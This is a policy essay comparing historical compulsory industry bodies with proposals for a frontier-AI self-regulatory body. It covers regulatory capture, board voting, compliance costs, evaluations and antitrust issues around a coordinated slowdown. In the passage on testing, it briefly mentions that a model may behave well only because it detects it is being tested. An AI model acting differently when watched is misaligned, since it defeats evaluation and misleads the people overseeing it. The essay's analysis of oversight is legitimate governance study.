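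But the Office was right to ask for more risk classes. With more classes, each contained fewer and more similar plants, and a firm's premium depended more on its own record. In the 1880s, the average association had between 6 and 7 classes. For the premiums that began in 1900, the Office asked the smelting and rolling-mill association of the Rhineland and Westphalia to move from 6 classes to 26, then offered to accept 13. The association adopted 7 and complained of "interference in the right of self-determination". It moved to 33 in 1910.

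The law also let an association raise or lower an individual firm's premium, but few did. The board of the north-western iron and steel association explained in 1914 that firms would flood it with requests for discounts, which would "only create dissatisfaction".

### Why insurers might want strict rules

When firms share the cost of accidents, each has less reason to be careful itself but a reason to want the other members to be careful. A manufacturer might leave the gears in its own factory uncovered, because others would pay for most of the injuries. It would still want the others to cover their gears, because it pays part of their bills. If a rule requires every firm to cover its gears, each pays for its own covers and stops paying for the injuries that covers prevent at other firms. Fifty equal firms voting together should accept any precaution that costs less than the accidents it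 prevents, even if none of them would take it alone.

This is a strong argument for letting an industry write its own safety rules because it does not rely on goodwill, but it works only if accidents cost the industry enough. German premiums averaged about 1.6 per cent of wages. The law capped compensation, and workers' health insurance funds paid for medical care during the first thirteen weeks after an accident. Guinnane and Streb conclude that accidents cost employers too little for them to want as much safety as the government did.

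Much of the pressure for rules therefore came from the supervisor, the Imperial Insurance Office, which could see accident reports from every industry and passed on what it learned. In 1890 it told the associations of 269 cases of workers caught in transmission belts and 731 of workers caught in gears, mostly uncovered ones. It urged the associations to require covers and to forbid changing belts at full speed.

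Firms often resisted such rules, and the fines for breaking them were small, averaging 51 marks for every million marks of wages in 1913. But the associations became stricter. The share of premiums they spent on writing and enforcing rules nearly doubled between 1900 and 1914, and they spent most of that money on inspectors.

### Accidents before 1914

The results seem poor at first sight. The associations recorded 9.7 accidents per thousand workers in 1914, more than twice the rate when the system began. The rate rose until 1907 and then declined.

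Minor accidents accounted for the rise. Deaths fell slowly, and serious non-fatal accidents fell by about half between the mid-1890s and 1914. The figures for minor accidents are unreliable because firms could easily have left a bruised arm out of their reports in one year and included a similar injury in another. Some minor accidents may also have been ones that would previously have crippled someone. A 10 per cent fall in serious accidents was associated with a 4.5 per cent rise in minor ones.

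To separate the associations' policies from general technical progress, Guinnane and Streb compare associations that changed their policies at different times. They allow for lasting differences between the associations and for anything that affected all of them in the same year. These are their estimates:

| Change in policy | Fatal accidents | Serious non-fatal accidents |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent more risk classes | 7.9 per cent fewer | 12.2 per cent fewer |
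| 10 per cent more spending on enforcement | 1.5 per cent fewer | 1.8 per cent fewer |

The larger effect, that of risk classes, is less certain. An association might have added classes because its accidents were already changing, and Guinnane and Streb admit that their method of ruling this out is probably weak for classes. The method works better for enforcement. Neither estimate shows what would have happened without the associations, because every firm the law covered had to belong to one.

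In the later journal version, *Incentives That (Could Have) Saved Lives*, Guinnane and Streb (2015) found that accidents would have fallen earlier and further if the associations had used their powers more consistently.

### The associations under the Nazis and today

The Nazi government kept the associations but ended their self-government. A 1934 law abolished their elected bodies and put a single leader in charge of each, under state supervision. Employers still had to belong and pay.

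West Germany restored the associations' self-government in 1951 and gave workers half the seats on their boards. The industrial associations still have this equal split, although employers pay the whole premium. The federal labour ministry must approve the associations' accident-prevention rules. The law now requires surcharges or discounts based on a firm's own accidents, which the boards were reluctant to use before 1914.

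Workers have the most to gain from strict rules and do not pay the premiums, so their votes should counterbalance the employers' interest in keeping costs down. This would be hard to copy in an AI body, because the people a frontier model might injure do not work for its developer and have no obvious organisation to speak for them.

### The power grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the rules that keep the main electricity grid stable. Utilities founded its predecessor in 1968, after a large blackout in 1965, and its standards were voluntary for almost forty years.

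Utilities already had some reason to care about one another's conduct, because a failure on one company's lines can spread to its neighbours. On 14 August 2003, high-voltage lines in Ohio sagged into trees that the utility FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall. Its alarm software had failed, so its operators did not understand what was happening. The resulting blackout affected about 50 million people in eight states and Ontario. FirstEnergy had violated several NERC standards, but NERC had no power to fine it.

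Proposals to make the standards binding had been stuck in Congress for years. After the blackout, a joint US and Canadian task force made binding standards its first recommendation, and Congress provided for them in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. The first took effect in June 2007. Shared risk had led the utilities to write rules together, but not all of them had followed those rules.

The owners, operators and users of the main grid must obey NERC's standards, but they do not have to join it. Electricity suppliers fund NERC according to how much power their customers use.

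NERC's long-standing voting method divides voters into ten segments, including transmission owners, generators, large customers, small customers and government bodies. Each segment normally has equal weight, however many voters it contains, and a standard needs two-thirds of the weighted vote to pass. Each company has one vote per segment, whatever its size, although a company that owns both power lines and power plants can vote in more than one segment. The method limits the influence of the largest companies, but it does less to stop the industry as a whole from resisting a costly standard, because just over a third of the weighted vote can block it.

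The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which supervises NERC, can approve a standard or send it back. It can also order NERC to write one on a particular subject, but it cannot rewrite a standard itself, a power the SEC does have over FINRA's rules. NERC's independent trustees can in some circumstances override a failed ballot to satisfy a FERC order.

Penalties can exceed $1 million a day for each violation, and none takes effect until at least 31 days after NERC notifies FERC. In 2019 NERC announced a $10 million settlement over 127 violations of its cybersecurity standards. It did not name the company, because details of a utility's weaknesses could help attackers. An AI body would have the same reason to keep some of its findings secret.

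NERC has been slowest to act on cold weather. In February 2011, freezing temperatures shut down power plants in Texas and neighbouring states. Staff from FERC and NERC investigated and recommended better protection against the cold. NERC then issued voluntary guidance instead of a binding standard, and FERC did not use its power to order one.

In February 2021 the plants froze again, and more than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power. The state attributed 246 deaths to the storm. FERC approved the first cold-weather standards that August, but they came from an inquiry into a 2018 cold spell and did not take effect until April 2023. In February 2023 FERC approved a stricter standard for generators but ordered NERC to tighten it. It approved revised versions in June 2024 and September 2025.

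Texas acted faster. Its legislature passed a law within four months of the storm, and its utility commission required generators to make basic preparations by that December. The state did not have to win a vote of the companies it regulated, though it had also done little after 2011. NERC's authority also has a gap unrelated to voting. It does not cover natural gas producers, although gas shortages were a major cause of the 2021 outages.

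When a power plant fails, its owner loses sales and pays for repairs, but customers bear most of the harm from a blackout and can seldom recover their losses. During the 2021 storm, the wholesale price in Texas reached $9,000 per megawatt-hour, hundreds of times its usual level. A plant that kept running could make very large profits, yet many owners had not protected their plants against the cold. Operators learn from the small faults that happen on the grid every day, but it is easy to treat a freeze that comes once in a decade as someone else's responsibility.

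### The same two tests for frontier AI

None of the five AI proposals includes a common fund for accidents. A developer whose model caused serious harm might face lawsuits and lose customers, some of them to its competitors. The competitors could also suffer if Congress or the White House restricted the whole industry in response. Developers therefore have some reason to want one another to be careful, as the utilities did, but they also have a reason to keep an incident quiet.

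If developers did insure one another, their incentive to set strict rules would be less diluted than in Germany. German iron and steel associations averaged about 6,000 plants each in 1914, while six companies signed the September accord. If the six shared costs equally, each would pay a sixth of the cost of every member's accidents, including its own, and that would be enough to make strict rules worthwhile.

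A German association could pay for the injuries its members were likely to cause, but a pandemic that someone engineered with a model's help could cost far more than all the AI developers own. Once the damage was enough to bankrupt them all, any further damage would cost them nothing. Shared liability would therefore do more to prevent moderate harms than to prevent the catastrophes that most worry supporters of an AI body.

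AI failures also differ in frequency. Models make mistakes and leak information often enough for a body to count the failures and find out which safeguards reduce them. Catastrophes are too rare to study that way, so an AI body would have to learn about them from tests and near misses, which makes reporting requirements important. SAFA, the planned voluntary body, would set rules for reporting incidents. ANCC's rule would be a useful precedent, because it covered serious breakdowns even when nobody was hurt and required reports to go to the government as well as the association.

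Even a good record of incidents would soon go out of date. German smelters complained that their premiums were based on machinery from before 1900, and frontier developers release new models within months of the previous ones. Models are also harder to test than boilers. A boiler that holds under extra pressure in the workshop will probably hold at normal pressure in the factory, but a model may behave well only because it detects that it is being tested.

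## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Eight bodies left enough of a record to compare. Portugal's row in the table covers sardine canning and Austria's covers the craft guilds, because these are the best documented. We cannot know how each industry would have developed without its compulsory body, so the last column gives the nearest available comparison.

| Body | Who had to join, pay or obey, and who decided | Who voted or held office | Supervisor | Main powers | Small firms and newcomers | Nearest comparison |
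|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian recognised associations | All firms in a category paid and obeyed; joining was optional; the state drew the categories | Officers needed approval from above | Ministry of Corporations, which made the final decisions | Advice on cartels and new plants | Refusals rose; large firms held unused licences | Officials as main advisers, 1933–37 |
| Portuguese canning bodies | All canners joined, paid and obeyed, by government decree | Canners, under state-appointed managers at first | Minister and a state institute | Export prices, quality, opinions on new plants | Small canners survived; newcomers often failed to get in | The ban on new canners before the consortium |
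| Austrian craft guilds | All craft producers joined, by law | Mostly medium-sized masters | Trade ministry | Minimum prices, advertising rules, fines | Guilds fined the cheapest sellers, small and large | The same trades before 1933 and after 1945 |
| US industry codes | All firms obeyed and many paid; joining was optional; the president approved each code | Mostly industry representatives | National Recovery Administration (NRA) | Prices, wages, sometimes capacity | Disputed | The same industries after 1935 |
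| FINRA and its predecessor | Brokers join, pay and obey, by act of Congress | Separate seats for each size of firm since 2007 | SEC, which can change rules | Conduct rules, penalties | Fewer small firms, for disputed reasons | Investment advisers |
| Italian boiler association | Boiler owners registered, paid and obeyed, by decree | Employers nominated two of three full auditors | Minister, who wrote the technical rules | Inspection | No sign of exclusion | Voluntary inspection in Britain |
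| German accident insurers | Employers joined, paid and obeyed, by law | More votes for larger firms, but less than in proportion | Imperial Insurance Office | Premiums, safety rules | Some marginal members overcharged | Associations with different policies |
| NERC | Grid companies obey, by act of Congress; joining is optional | Ten segments with equal weight | FERC, which can order a standard but not write one | Reliability standards, fines | No clear pattern | Its own voluntary standards before 2007 |

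The state supervised every one of these bodies and made the final decision on which firms had to obey, so neither feature can explain why some bodies kept newcomers out and others did not. The duty to join explains little either. Italian manufacturers, American firms under the codes and today's grid companies could all stay outside the association and still had to follow its rules, yet their experiences differed greatly.

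A body's powers and the people who held its offices explain the differences between the cases better than the type of government does. Industry did most harm to competitors where it had a say over entry or prices. Italy's boiler association worked under the same dictatorship as the licensing committees, but it judged only safety and fuel use.

### Do dominant firms always capture such bodies?

The evidence for this claim is weak, and Austria's craft guilds are the main counterexample. Masters with medium-sized businesses ran the guilds and set minimum prices that hurt both large craft firms and people who worked alone. Austria's unfinished estates are a less useful exception, because the government never set up the bodies that firms might have captured.

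The American codes are harder to interpret. Clarence Darrow's review board reported that large firms dominated many of them. But economists who blame the codes' collapse on cost differences between firms assume that in some industries the NRA let majorities of small, high-cost firms impose rules on more efficient rivals. Both accounts could be right, because the codes' effects varied greatly between industries and over time, as Taylor emphasises in *Deconstructing the Monolith*.

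Portugal's largest firms were less prominent in the guilds than one might expect. Makler, in *The Portuguese Industrial Elite and Its Corporative Relations*, reports a 1965 survey of 306 heads of companies with at least 50 workers. Of those who held office only in a guild, 45 per cent ran companies with 500 workers or more, only slightly more than the 42 per cent in the whole sample. Guild officers were often heirs to old family businesses in slow-moving industries such as textiles and food.

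The same survey casts doubt on the idea that big business took over the state coordination bodies that supervised the guilds. Williamson cites Makler's research for this idea, but Makler found only three or four company heads with senior posts in coordination bodies, federations or private trade associations. Williamson may have relied on Makler's other studies. The survey also counted past public posts, so the 46 per cent with guild or public office were not all doing two jobs at once.

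The largest Portuguese companies needed the guilds less because they could deal directly with ministers and hire senior officials. The Italian government also favoured large companies, as far as we know without prompting from an association. According to Williamson's *Corporatism and Fascist Italy (1922-39)*, it gave generous import quotas to about thirty of the largest and left the rest very short of raw materials. So dominant firms may do well even where they do not control the industry body.

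The more modest claim that dominant firms sometimes capture such a body has strong support. The best evidence is the Nasdaq scandal of the 1990s, when the largest dealers influenced the association that was supposed to police them. The Italian licences that large companies obtained and never used also support the claim.

### Does control over entry do more harm than control over standards?

The evidence is mixed but suggests that limits on entry held better than rules on price and quality. Portuguese canning is the most important case here because the same industry had influence over both kinds of restriction. Canners found ways around the price and quality rules within a few years, but a newcomer whom the guild opposed had fewer options. The cannery in Murtosa waited thirty years for permission to can fish in oil.

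This difference is unsurprising because firms that write a standard usually have to meet it themselves, so a needlessly strict one costs them money, whereas they lose nothing by keeping out a newcomer. Customers seldom find out what they would have gained from the competition.

But a standard can also keep firms out. Guilds in the Portuguese resin and wool industries set minimum sizes that small businesses could not meet. Control over prices may be as harmful as control over entry, since the Austrian guilds used price control to punish long-established members.

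The answer also depends on what counts as harm. Refusing a licence mostly costs customers and would-be competitors money, but a weak or late safety standard can kill people, as the lack of binding cold-weather rules may have done in Texas in 2021. Italy's boiler inspectors and Germany's accident insurers seem to have done little to exclude competitors, but they could still have failed by being too lenient.

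Nobody has a good estimate of the total cost of entry controls. Henriques notes that the effect of licensing on the growth of Portugal's main industries is still not entirely clear. In Italy, productivity growth had already slowed several years before the licensing law.

### Is compulsion itself the cause?

The evidence that compulsion caused the abuses is weak, because compulsory bodies behaved worse under some governments than under others. Austria is the best test. Guild membership was compulsory there both before and after the dictatorship, but the fines and informers date from the mid-1930s. German employers also had to insure one another under every regime, but they lost their self-government only under the Nazis.

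Firms have also fixed prices through voluntary bodies, as members of the New York Stock Exchange did with their commissions. Voluntary rules can also constrain firms too little, as the North American power grid's reliability rules did before the 2003 blackout.

Portugal's farm workers suffered more from having no organisation than from having to join one. The regime planned a *casa do povo* (people's house) in every rural parish to represent them, but *The History of Corporatism* reports that by the mid-1960s only about one parish in six had one. Elsewhere, farm workers had no official body, and the state's ban on independent ones left them with no organisation at all. This suited employers who wanted to keep wages low.

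Democracy may not be the only reason Austria's guilds behave better now than in 1936, because the country is also much richer and is no longer in a depression.

Democracy did not prevent the Nasdaq scandal either, although independent academics and a free press helped to end it. Compulsory membership still makes such failures harder to escape, because members cannot simply leave.

### Does supervision prevent capture?

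Supervision can limit capture, but the evidence on whether it prevents capture is mixed. The Nasdaq scandal is the most important evidence because the SEC had both expertise and strong legal powers, whereas weaker supervisors failed for more obvious reasons.

Williamson argues that Italy's Ministry of Corporations lacked the staff and competence to judge applications for new plants, so the corporations' advice became binding in practice. The ministry also depended on employers to enforce price controls, because only they had the statistics it needed to check their prices. "Binding" is probably too strong for steel and artificial fibres, where the government got the plants it wanted, but it fits better for ordinary applications in which the government had no interest of its own.

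Portugal's civil service was more capable and could regulate industry without delegating the work. But senior officials and business leaders became so closely connected that, according to *The History of Corporatism*, it was hard to tell public interests from private ones.

According to Makler, the president of a large modern company had typically been an assistant professor, then a deputy minister, and sometimes a full minister. Makler's survey found no comparable movement from business into high national office, although a generation earlier the canner Sebastião Ramires had become a minister, in 1932. Officials who hope to run a large company later have a reason to please large companies while in office, but the survey did not test whether they acted on it.

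Expertise is also of little use if the supervisor does not act. The NRA took some care before it approved a code. *Cartels or Fair Competition* explains in a case study of pencil makers that an official decided whether the draft fairly represented small and large firms, workers and consumers, and then anyone with an interest could testify at a public hearing. But enforcement after approval was much weaker. FERC likewise did not use its power to order a cold-weather standard after the Texas power failures of 2011.

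Germany's Imperial Insurance Office is the best example of useful supervision, because it saw accident reports from every industry and members could appeal to it against their premiums. Even so, one association resisted for about a decade when the Office asked it for more risk classes.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

This comparison rests on a few cases, several of which are famous because something went wrong. An industry body that worked well would attract fewer historians, so capture may look more common than it was. Repression has the opposite effect, because unions, newspapers and courts in the three dictatorships had little freedom to expose abuses, many of which probably left no record.

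The cases also influenced one another. Portugal's labour statute drew on Italy's, later Portuguese guilds copied the canners' consortium, and FINRA's predecessor grew out of an American code. The eight bodies therefore provide less evidence than eight independent cases would. Most of the detailed Portuguese evidence comes from canning, which by Madureira's figures accounted for a little over 3 per cent of manufacturing output in the early 1930s.

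According to *The History of Corporatism*, Italy and Portugal also shared weak liberal democracy, limited industrialisation, a divide between fragmented and highly concentrated industries, and large companies that depended on the state. Governments in such countries might have favoured their biggest companies under any system.

The timing makes it even harder to isolate the effect of the industry bodies. The Depression made firms everywhere want protection. In Italy, the corporations gained influence over licences in the same years that autarky shut out foreign competitors and preparations for war gave the government its own reasons to favour heavy industry.

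Comparisons within one country avoid some of these problems. The German accident insurers offer the best one, though it compares associations only with one another. The Italian comparison is harder to interpret because the list of licensed industries grew just before industry representatives took over as the main advisers. The American codes ended abruptly in 1935, but many firms had stopped obeying them in 1934, which makes it harder to compare the periods before and after.

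## How dominant developers could capture an AI body, and what might stop them

The largest AI developers could use an industry body to harm their competitors even without formal control over entry or prices. They could decide which companies it covers, control its votes, set requirements that only they can afford, supply its staff and tests, or win permission to make joint decisions that antitrust law would otherwise forbid. A government could also use the body against companies it dislikes, and some defences against one of these dangers make the other worse.

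### Drawing the boundary

A low threshold would make small companies pay for tests designed for much larger ones, while a high threshold would exempt them but deny them a vote on standards that might bind them as soon as they grew. SAFA, the voluntary body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, is the proposal most open to abuse here because, according to 李, it would write the criteria and benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation.

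Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, calls the big developers' plans "a cartel by any other name". In an essay on Cohere's website, he compares them with the history of credit ratings. In 1975 the SEC needed reliable bond ratings for its capital rules, so it designated three rating agencies, but it never published criteria for others to qualify. Twenty-five years later there were still only three. Bond issuers paid for the ratings, and the agencies later gave their highest grade to securities backed by subprime mortgages.

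The SEC designated a few more credit rating agencies in the 1980s and early 1990s, but mergers brought the number back to three, and in 2006 Congress created a public procedure for applicants. The unpublished criteria help explain why there were so few agencies, but not why their ratings were wrong. An agency that issuers pay has a reason to be lenient however many competitors it has, and more competition could make it more lenient.

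The rating agencies were evaluators, so they resemble the auditors SAFA would certify more than the AI developers. Gomez's example is therefore a good argument for publishing the criteria for auditors and for not letting developers choose and pay their own, as the September accord does.

Thomas would let the supervisor set the threshold and designate individual companies that had clearly arranged their affairs to escape the rules. Members would lose their vote on the threshold but keep some influence, because the supervisor would need advice on the planned capability test, and many of the people who understand such tests best work for the members.

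Someone must also decide which harms the body deals with. *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* (Gondwe, 2026) argues that Google's proposal treats cyberattacks and biological weapons as exceptional dangers that need a new regulator, and leaves most other harms to existing law. Those include harms from software that ranks job applicants and from AI summaries that draw readers away from local newspapers. Google has a commercial interest in how the law treats these summaries.

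But a narrow remit also limits what dominant developers could gain by capturing the body, as the record of Italy's boiler association suggests.

### Votes and board seats

Suppose an AI body has five member companies, three of which always vote together. If the members elect ten industry governors by majority vote, the three would win every election by three votes to two and fill all ten seats. Under Thomas's plan, an independent governor needs majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independents. The three companies could then block any independent candidate, but they could not appoint one without the independents' consent.

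Other ways of choosing the industry governors would not remove this veto:

| How members choose industry governors | Seats for the three | Seats for the other two | Can the three block independents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote for each of ten seats | 10 | 0 | Yes |
| Ten seats in proportion to votes | 6 | 4 | Yes |
| One seat for each company | 3 | 2 | Yes |

Thomas might allow each founding company one seat at first, because the founders may insist on it, and would switch to elections once membership had grown.

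The veto could give industry governors a majority. Under Thomas's plan, ten of them would serve alongside 12 or 13 independents. If they vetoed every replacement for a departing independent, they would outnumber the independents after three or four departures. With staggered five-year terms, that would take less than two years. The supervisor could also veto a candidate, but nothing in Thomas's published plan lets it fill an empty seat.

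Letting independents stay until they are replaced would maintain their numbers, but it would also let the three companies keep a friendly governor in office indefinitely by rejecting every successor. It would be better to combine proportional elections with a lower threshold. If a candidate needed only four of the ten industry governors as well as a majority of the independents, the two companies outside the bloc could supply the industry votes.

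The three companies could influence the rules without a majority, because their ten governors could pass a rule with the support of only two independents.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could form such a bloc. They would be three of five members if the others were Meta and xAI, and they have already agreed to plan SAFA together. Google is also a large investor in Anthropic, and Thomas includes voting blocs based on cross-ownership among the things independent governors should guard against.

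But the three are fierce competitors. Thomas expects members to want their rivals scrutinised, because each rule burdens some developers more than others. Members might therefore agree on little except a rule that keeps newcomers out. In Germany's accident insurance associations, where a few large firms could outvote many small ones, members argued most about how to divide costs among themselves.

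### The cost of complying

If tests, audits and paperwork cost every member $50 million a year, a company with annual revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.25 per cent of it on compliance, and a company with $200 million would spend 25 per cent. The larger company might support an expensive rule that did little for safety, because its smaller rival would have to spend a hundred times as large a share of revenue to comply. Portugal's resin and wool guilds put small businesses at a similar disadvantage by imposing minimum sizes.

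In *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a Patriot Post column, Erick Erickson argues that a large company can easily absorb the fixed cost of an audit and a startup cannot, whereas legal liability grows with what a product does. Erickson says that Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote most of the column. It notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked Congress for audits in a September essay that did not mention product liability.

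Supporters reply that most small companies would be exempt and that, in Thomas's words, "any participation costs pale beside frontier-scale compute". The claim about costs is clearly true of a developer that spends billions of dollars a year, but less clear of one that has only just crossed the threshold. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would take about 69 million hours to perform 10^26. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, the training run would cost about $140 million, and a $50 million annual burden would be more than a third of that. As computing gets cheaper, that share will rise unless the supervisor raises the threshold.

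But revenue can understate how much money a startup has. A company with $200 million in sales may have raised several billion from investors, whose money would cover the costs of compliance.

Legislators have tried to protect small developers by applying AI rules only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. According to Lawfare, startups say this doesn't spare them higher compliance costs. One reason may be that large customers ask their suppliers to meet the same standards.

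Thomas wants startups that train frontier models to be members, because a company outside the body has nobody to represent it there. The charge on compute providers would make the biggest users of compute contribute the most to the body's budget, but each developer would still have to pay its own compliance staff. The body could help small members by paying for their tests, as the supervisor would for open-weight models, but larger members might object to subsidising a competitor.

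### Borrowed staff, data and tests

Nobody can test an unreleased model without its developer's help. The body would need access to the model, information about how the developer trained it, and people who understand both. Italy's Ministry of Corporations depended on employers in a similar way when it tried to control prices, because only they had the figures it needed.

A developer could take advantage of this without lying to anyone. If its engineers help design a test, they will naturally suggest measuring the dangers they already know how to reduce. Abdu and Jacobs, in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, note that AI companies also play a major role in designing and marketing the evaluations that policymakers want to use. Companies such as Scale AI have also set, or helped set, many safety validation standards at the British and American governments' AI safety institutes, according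 to the AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*.

Thomas's main safeguard is a permanent staff who would report to the board and earn about as much as the developers' engineers. Safety officers inside each company might also need a licence from the body before they could approve a test, so an officer who gave in to an employer would risk losing it. But Thomas would also second engineers from member companies to the committees that draft the rules. This would keep the committees up to date, but members' employees would write the first drafts.

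Gondwe wants limits on movement between the regulator and the companies it oversees. Strict limits would be hard to maintain in such a small field. 李 reports that SAFA's planners considered Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano for scientific adviser. Barnes runs METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Christiano advises CAISI, the government's testing centre, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Both are well qualified, and Christiano's roles show how often the same experts serve both government and developers.

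METR is already at the centre of this dispute. In the September essay, Amodei offered outside evaluators "desks in our offices, access badges, and company laptops" and named METR as a suitable group. Within a day, Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's former AI adviser, answered that METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff".

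The political scientist Dave Karpf is more worried that evaluators might lack the power to act on what they find. Amodei compares them to the regulators who work inside banks, but Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank regulators have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. Even a fully independent evaluator may achieve little if the company can ignore the findings.

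Developers could also gain from an evaluator's lack of staff. OpenAI's June blueprint would require CAISI to evaluate models before release, but CAISI could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed the deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology observes that the evaluation would therefore constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the capacity to carry it out. Pausing the deadline while a developer withheld information would remove one reason to withhold it, but would not help an evaluator that had too much work.

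Publishing summaries of the audits, as Gondwe proposes, would let outsiders notice a test that every model passes. It would be less useful for the most dangerous capabilities, where the details have to stay secret.

### Permission to slow down together

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) goes further than asking for audits, arguing that developers must "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis supported the idea, according to The Straits Times.

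A joint slowdown is legally much riskier than a joint test. Competitors can often share information about a hazard, or agree on how to measure it, and still compete to sell the best model. But if they agree to hold their models back, they restrict output, as a cartel does. In June, the lawyer Nicholas Felstead warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic was then discussing.

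A lawsuit reported nine days after Amodei's essay accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of illegally coordinating a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers (Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)).

If only the leading developers slow down, their competitors catch up. Erickson puts the best open models, including Meta's, about four months behind the best closed ones. If every developer has to slow down, the leaders keep their lead and spend less on defending it. A leader that wanted a cartel would therefore want the slowdown to bind everyone, but so would a leader that sincerely feared an accident, because a competitor's model could cause one too.

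The companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption covering a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Earlier in 2026, senators had tried to add a narrower exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

Critics on the left and the right reacted similarly. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and want to structure safety talks differently. Sacks told the companies to stop pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both more regulation and an antitrust exemption (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of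 AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

The two requests are consistent, though, because a company that expects to lose customers if it alone is careful has reason to want either a law or an agreement that makes its competitors careful too.

Gomez cites as a precedent the exemption from competition law that European carmakers obtained in 1985. The carmakers argued that they needed control over who could sell and service cars because cars were complex and safety-critical. The US industry codes of 1933 are a closer match, because their antitrust exemption covered agreements among direct competitors.

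Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a statutory exemption, and many preferred government guidance. One warned of a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another cited the Supreme Court's 1978 decision against the National Society of Professional Engineers. The society had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe work, and the Court refused to accept safety as an excuse for suppressing competition.

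The main form of guidance would be a business review letter, in which the Justice Department states whether it intends to challenge a plan. A letter would reassure companies that want to test models together. Lawfare argues that even a perceived legal threat can deter cautious companies from cooperating, and suggests a safe harbour like the one that already lets companies share information about cyberattacks. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate implies (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). But a letter would not stop customers from suing, and it is poorly suited to a slowdown. The Mercatus Center, which favours free markets, would ask whether a collaboration restricts output, coordinates prices, excludes rivals or suppresses innovation, and even a sincere slowdown would restrict output on purpose.

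Congress could avoid the problem by having the government decide on any slowdown, as the SAFE AI Act would. Companies would then be obeying a law rather than making an agreement, so they would need no exemption. They could still lobby for a limit that suited them, but they would have to persuade officials who do not profit from it.

A lasting cartel may be unlikely in any case. Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, points to the fierce rivalry among technology executives and to Mark Zuckerberg's refusal to take part. Each company would also be tempted to train a better model in secret. A safety agreement needs outside monitors because they could catch such cheating, but this would also make a cartel more stable.

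### What each side stands to gain

Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, accepts that AI is dangerous and needs guardrails, but says a "small group of companies in Silicon Valley" should not be in charge of them (The Canadian Press' *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (2026)). Cohere sells AI to banks, telecommunications companies and defence ministries. It competes with the companies Gomez criticises and could win customers if foreign governments distrusted American suppliers.

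Meta can easily afford to comply, since by Erickson's figures it made more than $60 billion in profit last year. A slowdown that stopped it from catching up would hurt it more, as would rules that made open models harder to release. Nvidia sells the chips that developers use, so it would probably lose sales if they trained fewer large models. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the recent warnings about AI "irresponsible" and said the prediction that AI could destroy humanity was "not grounded on science". Both companies nevertheless signed the September accord, which does not require a slowdown.

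The proposers have at least as much money at stake. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make AI's risks worse, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. The company had just made a profit two quarters in a row, was boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf observes that Amodei's worries had not led him to delay the sale.

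Google can pay for testing out of the profits of its other businesses. OpenAI, by contrast, was on course to lose about $14 billion in 2026, according to Erickson, so a slower race could save it money.

A slowdown would also hurt its supporters. Investors in a newly listed AI company are paying mostly for future growth, so a chief executive who promises less of it may get a lower price for the shares. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has led to accusations of regulatory capture before.

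Motives are therefore a poor guide to whether a proposal is sound, because everyone has them. A better test is whether a company supports rules that would work against its own interests. Anthropic's draft bill, which one critic thought weak, counts against the company on that test.

### A supervisor with favourites

The government could also misuse an AI body, and its recent dealings with Anthropic make this a practical concern. The Defense Department designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in a dispute that raised questions such as whether the military should use language models in lethal autonomous weapons. On 26 March 2026 Judge Rita Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*. Three months later the government used export controls to make Anthropic disable two models.

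An AI body would give a hostile administration subtler ways to punish a company, because the supervisor in Thomas's plan could misuse ordinary powers such as approving the budget and enforcing the rules. An official could investigate the company's models thoroughly and its competitors' models lightly without accusing it of anything unusual, and each investigation would look reasonable on its own.

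Favoured companies with governors on the board might help the government treat a rival strictly, because they would have a commercial reason to go along with it. The government and the dominant developers could then both misuse the body, as the government and the craft association did in Austria when the association campaigned against Jewish competitors.

A supervisor could also do harm by failing to act, because no rule could take effect without its approval. Trump has dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes". An administration that believed this could leave the body's strict rules unapproved, and developers would then face only the weak ones.

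Thomas proposes a board that the president cannot dismiss, whose members would serve staggered terms of more than four years. Courts could enforce limits on the supervisor's power to change rules, and the supervisor would have to take public comments before ordering a new rule.

These protections would be most useful against open interference with the rules, because a court can examine the text. They would do less about selective enforcement, which is hard to prove. Court cases also take time, and if a developer wins after eight months, its model may already be out of date.

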